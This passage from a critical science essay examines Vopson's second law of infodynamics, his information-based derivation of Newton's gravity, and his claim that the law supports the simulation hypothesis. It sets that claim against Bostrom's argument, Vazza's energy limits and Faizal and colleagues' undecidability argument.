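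In *Is Information Physical and Does It Have Mass?*, Burgin and Mikkilineni (2022) accept Landauer's principle but distinguish a bit from whatever carries it. The same bit can be a mark on paper or a voltage in a circuit. These carriers have different masses, so the mass must belong to them rather than to the bit. Burgin and Mikkilineni's wider theory places information in a realm like Plato's world of Forms, but this argument doesn't depend on that theory.

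Vopson's proposal makes testable predictions. One test in the Information Physics Institute posts is to weigh a kilogram of copper before and after changing its temperature by 100 K. The predicted difference is 3.33 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms. By E = mc², that much mass is equivalent to 3 million joules, but heating a kilogram of copper by 100 K takes only about 38,500 joules. Ordinary measurements of heat capacity therefore already contradict the prediction, which is too large by a factor of nearly 80.

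AIP's *A proposed experimental test for the mass-energy-information equivalence principle* describes another test, which would measure the information stored in an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, by annihilating them. Besides the usual gamma rays, the experimenters would look for two infrared photons with a wavelength of about 50 micrometres. In June 2025 the institute still listed both tests as proposals.

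Norton rejects the broader idea that information is a fundamental part of physics. Much of the support for that idea comes from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so lowers entropy. One tradition holds that the demon fails because learning about molecules creates entropy, while Landauer's holds that erasing the demon's memory creates it. Norton argues that neither explanation is needed, because in a closed system the range of accessible states, measured as a volume, stays the same in every process, and that volume determines the entropy. He regards calling the volume "information" as mere labelling.

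Norton also calculates that a single molecular-scale step with 20 to 1 odds of success creates about 3k of entropy, more than four times the k ln 2 usually attributed to a bit. Many physicists disagree with him about Landauer's principle, but even if they are right, the heat released during erasure does not show that the bit had mass.

### Gravity on a grid

Vopson models space as a grid of cells, each one Planck length wide, or 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A cell records a 1 if it contains matter and a 0 if it is empty. In his example, four equal particles occupy separate cells in a grid of 100. The information entropy, H, is 0.242 bits per cell, or 24.2 bits in total. If the particles merge into one cell, H drops to 0.081 bits per cell, or 8.1 bits in total. He argues that the law therefore pulls matter together, and that this pull is gravity.

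Gravity acts at a distance, but H in this grid does not depend on distance. The four particles give 24.2 bits whether they are in neighbouring cells or opposite corners. H changes only when two of them land in the same cell, so the law does not explain why they would move before then. Vopson says they meet at their centre of mass, but the total would be 8.1 bits wherever they met. Each cell records only whether it contains matter, so a star and a speck of dust have the same effect on H.

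To derive Newton's law, Vopson uses the idea of an entropic force. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its long molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones, so contracting raises its entropy. If entropy changes by ΔS over a distance Δr, the force is

F = T ΔS/Δr

and it points towards higher entropy. Vopson puts S_info into the same equation but says that his force points towards lower entropy. That requires a minus sign. Without one, the equation makes the particles repel each other.

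He then considers a small mass m at a distance R from a large mass M, and makes these substitutions:

- Δr = ħ/(mc), a quantum length known as the reduced Compton wavelength of the small mass. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.
- ΔS = k ln 2 · H, for a movement of one cell.
- T = Mc²/(N · H · k ln 2), which comes from the mass-energy-information equivalence if the whole of M is the mass of the N·H bits in the grid.
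- N = R²/L², the number of cells, where L is the Planck length and L² = Għ/c³.

The terms k ln 2 and H cancel, leaving F = Mmc³/(ħN). Putting in N gives F = GMm/R², which is Newton's law.

The substitutions already contain much of this result. The gravitational constant G enters through the Planck length, whose definition includes G. The inverse square comes from counting cells on a surface. The small mass appears only because Vopson equates the width of a cell with its Compton wavelength, and the two match only for a mass of around 10⁻⁸ kilograms. An electron's Compton wavelength, for example, is more than 10²² cell widths.

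The entropy change is wrong as well. Vopson calculates it by subtracting the information in N − 1 cells from the information in N cells. But moving a particle doesn't remove a cell, and he says earlier in the paper that space cannot vanish. With N fixed, the entropy change is zero, so the force is zero too.

Even if a cell did disappear, the entropy would not change by k ln 2 · H. Vopson plots H for grids of up to 10,000 cells to show that removing one cell barely changes H, but the formula multiplies H by the number of cells, so the small difference matters. For two objects in 10,000 cells, the correct change is about a tenth of his value, and at a distance of one metre it is about 1/160 of his value. The discrepancy grows slowly with distance, so the corrected force would not follow an inverse-square law.

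The argument also requires an extreme temperature. For the Earth and a stone on its surface, the number of cells N is about 1.6 × 10⁸³, but the grid holds only about 550 bits because matter occupies just two cells. Those bits would have the mass of the Earth only at about 10⁶² K, compared with about 1.5 × 10⁷ K at the centre of the Sun.

Vopson presents his work as complementing a 2011 theory by the physicist Erik Verlinde. Verlinde also treats gravity as an entropic force, but his force arises from information on imaginary surfaces called holographic screens and points towards higher entropy. Vopson acknowledges that his own force points towards lower entropy, but he says that his law governs the dynamics of information, which Verlinde had left to "some unknown rules". Vopson's law cannot supply those rules, because it lowers entropy and the force in Verlinde's theory depends on entropy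 rising.

Hossenfelder had studied Verlinde's theory and considered its mathematics correct, according to TwinMind's *Gravity Proves That We Live In A Simulation, Physicist Claims*, a machine-made summary of her video about Vopson's paper. One of her objections to Vopson was that swapping the ones and zeros leaves H unchanged, so the same reasoning could also be used to argue that matter spreads out. This is true of a crowded grid. If 96 of the 100 cells contain matter, merging particles raises H until half the cells are empty. In a sparse grid like Vopson's, merging particles lowers H, so the lack of any dependence on distance is the more serious problem.

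Hossenfelder also gave the usual explanation of why clumping doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, which is that the entropy of the matter falls but the entropy that physicists assign to gravity rises by more. Vopson writes that physical entropy and information entropy both fall when matter clumps. His cosmological argument requires the two to change in opposite directions, so clumping would have to raise physical entropy somewhere else, and he does not say where.

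The video came out on 28 May 2025, and Vopson quotes her verdict that the paper "makes no sense at all". He replied two days later in *IPI Letters* and included a full transcript of the video. He is the journal's editor-in-chief, according to the Information Physics Institute's *IPI Talk* (2024). His own grid provides the kind of counter-example he had found missing from the video, because moving two particles from neighbouring cells to opposite corners leaves H unchanged.

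## Whether the law would point to a simulation

The second law of infodynamics could be true even though Vopson's evidence for it is weak. Suppose it is. Vopson argues that it would then support the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our universe is a computation run by someone or something outside it. Vopson makes this argument in one paragraph at the end of his 2023 paper, and it has four steps:

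1. The law holds throughout the universe.
2. Minimising information amounts to compressing data.
3. A simulation of a universe as complex as ours would need built-in compression to save memory and computing power.
4. The universe therefore appears to be a simulation.

Vopson hedges in places. In the 2023 paper, he writes that the law underpins the simulation hypothesis "to some degree", and in the abstract he acknowledges a "lack of evidence" for the idea. In the 2025 gravity paper, he calls his earlier suggestion speculative and writes that whether the universe is a computational construct "remains an open question". He also compares the rule that no two electrons in an atom can have the same four quantum numbers to the rule that variables in a program must be distinguishable.

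Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained. At most, compression would make a simulation more probable, and how much more depends on how likely we would be to see compression in a universe that isn't simulated.

### Losing data is not compressing it

A computer can rebuild the original from a losslessly compressed file. In a file of 1,000 bits where a tenth of the bits, scattered at random, are ones, H is 0.469 bits per symbol, so N·H is 469 bits. A very good compression program could shorten the file to about 469 bits. Zeros and ones would then be almost equally common, so H would rise to nearly 1. The fall in N offsets the rise in H, so S_info stays the same.

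In Vopson's examples, S_info falls because content disappears or changes. Nobody can recover the word INFORMATION from the scrambled magnetic film, and a viral genome with a U in place of a C contains no record of the C.

Lossy compression is a better comparison. JPEG compression permanently discards detail, but mostly detail that viewers won't miss. In a 2023 University of Portsmouth press release, Vopson compares his law to a computer "deleting or compressing waste code", but heat erases useful bits as readily as useless ones.

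It is also unclear why compression inside the simulators' computer would appear to us as a law of physics. Lossless compression doesn't change how a film looks, because viewers see the decoded pictures, and simulated people would likewise see the decoded world.

### What a simulator would have to store

Vopson's magnetic film has about 440,000 grains. Just after the word is written, each of the 88 squares is uniform, so a program could describe the film with 88 bits plus the layout. Once heat has scrambled the grains, S_info has fallen to zero by Vopson's count, but an exact description could take up to 440,000 bits, one per grain.

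As thermodynamic entropy rises, it takes more bits to specify a system's exact microscopic arrangement. The second law of thermodynamics therefore makes an exact snapshot of the universe harder to compress over time. If the physics is deterministic, simulators could store only the starting conditions and recompute the rest when needed, which would save memory but take more processing time. A fall in the entropy of letter frequencies would barely reduce the memory or processing time needed.

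Vopson argues that gravity saves computing power because one object is easier to track than many. This is true if the program treats a planet as a single point. An exact simulation would still have to follow every atom after a dust cloud collapses into a planet, and the atoms would collide more often. Simulators could approximate the planet when nobody was looking closely, but they could do the same with the dust cloud.

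We also don't know that memory is scarce for the simulators. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) points out that people inside a simulation cannot tell what resources are available outside it, and that numbers that seem enormous to us might be trivial there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we should assume anything about the simulators' aims, or even that there are any simulators, since a computer could arise from random fluctuations of matter. Still, it is reasonable to guess that simulators would economize, because if their resources are fixed, they can run many more simulations when each one uses less.

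### How far the law could move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of finding the law in a simulated universe divided by the probability of finding it in an unsimulated one. Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that we are simulated, or odds of 1 to 9. If the law is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 2 to 9, a credence of 18%, and a ratio of 10 would raise them to 10 to 9, or 53%. If the law were half as probable in a simulated universe as in an unsimulated one, the credence would drop to about 5%.

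Vopson calls the law a "cosmological necessity" because he thinks it follows from thermodynamics in an expanding universe. If he is right, the law would hold in any such universe with the same thermodynamics, simulated or not, so it would be little evidence that ours is simulated.

Vopson's argument would be strongest if he dropped the claim that the law is necessary and argued only that simulators with limited memory are more likely than unguided nature to produce it. If the law held in 30% of simulated universes and 10% of unsimulated ones, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a 10% credence that our universe is simulated would rise to 25%. But those percentages are invented, and with only one universe to observe, we have no obvious way to estimate the real ones.

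A loss of information would be more persuasive evidence if ordinary physics couldn't explain it but a programmer's effort to save computing resources could. For instance, records might vanish faster than heat could erase them, and only if nobody was going to consult them again. Vopson has found nothing like this. Heat erases the data on the magnetic film, and biased mutation explains most of the fall in the virus's entropy.

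### Bostrom's argument from counting observers

The best-known case for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously does not depend on any physical sign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003 and restates it in his FAQ. According to Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have enormous computing power.
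2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their evolutionary history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning behind the third option is that if civilisations commonly survive and run many such simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Suppose there are 99 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and none can tell which they are. If they all guess that they are simulated, 99% will be right. Bostrom concludes that each should be 99% confident of being simulated.

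Bostrom's argument doesn't establish which option is true. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a figure, although *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to him an earlier estimate of around 20%. Critics can dispute whether a computer could produce conscious minds, or whether counting observers is the right way to assign probabilities. Evidence about humanity's future also matters, since discovering a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation would make the first option more likely and the third less likely. None of this depends on the entropy of a virus, so Bostrom's argument would be unaffected if Vopson's law turned out to be false.

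Bostrom doubts that we could detect a simulation against the simulators' wishes. The simulators could announce themselves by making a window pop up in front of us, but they could also prevent anomalies or edit the memories of anyone who noticed one. The philosopher David Chalmers says in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that we cannot know we are not in a simulation.

Hossenfelder has objected that a programmer would have to know when a simulated mind was about to notice a contradiction, and would then need consistent data to show that mind. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Reversible Simulations* that simulators could wait until a physicist reported an anomaly, then rewind the program, add more detail and run it again. If simulators are that careful, a simulated universe is less likely to show an obvious memory-saving law, which lowers Vopson's likelihood ratio.

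Bostrom's FAQ covers supposed glitches and several physicists' attempts to test or refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't mention Vopson.

### A more specific physical test

Physicists already calculate the strong nuclear force by replacing continuous space with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage started from this technique and asked what the inhabitants would notice if someone had simulated our whole universe on a cubic grid.

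On such a grid, the relation between a particle's energy and momentum depends on its direction of travel relative to the grid's axes. The spacing also sets a maximum energy, which is higher for a finer grid. The most energetic cosmic rays are therefore the best place to look. Their numbers drop off at around 10²⁰ electronvolts. The usual explanation is that these particles lose energy by colliding with radiation left over from the Big Bang. If the grid caused the drop instead, the directions of the highest-energy rays would show the symmetry of a cube. Beane and colleagues calculated from the energies already observed that the spacing can be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

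A cubic pattern would be real evidence, since we would expect it from a grid but not from standard physics. Failing to find one would be much less informative. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid would hide the effect and that better simulation methods would mask other signs. Bostrom adds that advanced simulators would have little reason to use a crude method or waste computing power on a uniform grid across the whole universe.

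Vopson's gravity paper also models space as a grid, but its cells are one Planck length wide, about 60 million times smaller than the limit set by the cosmic rays. Vopson doesn't predict a comparable directional pattern.

### Two arguments against a simulated universe

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimates how much energy a simulation would need. Like Vopson, he starts from the idea that information is physical. He uses a theoretical limit on how much information a region of space can hold, and Landauer-type reasoning about the energy needed to process that information.

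Simulating the visible universe down to the Planck length would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating the Earth alone at that scale would require converting roughly an entire globular cluster of stars into energy, and about as much again for every step of the program.

Vazza's third case is a coarser simulation of Earth, with only enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos passing through the planet. Storing the initial data would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes. But simulating the neutrinos requires extremely short time steps, so even a black hole used as a computer would need geological ages to simulate one second. Running it in real time would mean converting more matter into energy each second than all the stars in the visible universe contain.

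These limits apply only to simulators whose physics is like ours. Vazza varied the constants of nature at random and found combinations that would make the coarse simulation of Earth feasible, but they differ from ours by orders of magnitude. He says the question cannot be tested if the simulator's universe has entirely different laws.

Bostrom replies that Vazza misses the point, since a simulation needs only enough detail to convince the people inside it. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's 2003 remark that simulating everything "down to the quantum level is obviously infeasible".

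Simulating human minds could take far less computation than simulating every atom in the observable universe. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* estimates that one mind would need 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ operations per second, and that all the atoms together would need more than 10⁸⁰. Even at the upper figure for a mind, eight billion minds would need only about 10³⁰.

Vazza had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that simulating a shared, consistent world soon requires a detailed model of the planet once its inhabitants do experiments. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. In April 2026, Vazza (2026) joked on Mastodon that the two sides could keep telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and said he stood by his view.

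Vazza's calculations are a bigger problem for Vopson than for Bostrom. The Planck-scale grid in Vopson's gravity paper is close to the full-resolution simulation that Vazza rules out for simulators with our physics. Vopson's argument therefore requires simulators who have far more computing power than our physics allows, but whose memory is still limited enough that they need his law.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further and call the simulation hypothesis logically impossible. They rely on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that no purely algorithmic theory can capture all of physics, and conclude that a simulation could not reproduce the universe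 because it is an algorithm.

But a computer can run a system without being able to prove everything about it. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A laptop can calculate each step, even though no method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes this objection to Faizal and colleagues. To rule out a simulation, they would have to show that the universe must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

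Faizal and colleagues also appeal to a disputed argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding can reach truths no algorithm can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects Penrose's view in *On whether we're living in a simulation* and thinks known physics points towards a computable universe. *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (Khan, 2026) calls the work "genuinely important", but Khan has written related papers with Faizal. The paper by Faizal and colleagues does not cite Vopson, but if they were right, the prior odds of a simulation would be zero and his law could not raise them.

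### Reception and the proposed experiment

The simulation claim has attracted more attention in the media than in journals. The Portsmouth press release presents the law as a discovery and quotes Vopson as hoping to move the simulation hypothesis from philosophy into "mainstream science". He also made the case to general readers in *The Conversation*. Crowdfunding helped pay for the gravity research.

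In *Optimizing Mechanism*, a popular article for IFLScience, Felton (2025) concluded that the gravity paper "does not appear to offer up much in the way of intriguing evidence". He also objected that calling gravity a product of simulation only moves the real laws of physics into the simulators' universe.

Researchers responding to Vopson's work in print have mostly written about viral genomes, the meaning of infodynamics or the claim that information has mass. The discussion on the Peaceful Science forum was also mainly about genetics.

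Vopson said in the press release the next step was empirical testing and suggested his electron-positron experiment, which was still a proposal in June 2025. At room temperature, his figure of 1.509 bits per particle gives each of the two infrared photons an energy of about 0.027 electronvolts and a wavelength of 46 micrometres, close to his published prediction. Each of the usual gamma rays, at 511,000 electronvolts, has nearly 20 million times as much energy.

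Finding the infrared photons would support Vopson's claim that the information stored in particles has energy and mass. It would not show that S_info falls over time, and Vopson wrote in 2023 that the law applies whether or not information has mass. Finding the photons would favour a simulation only if they were more likely in a simulated universe than in an unsimulated one.
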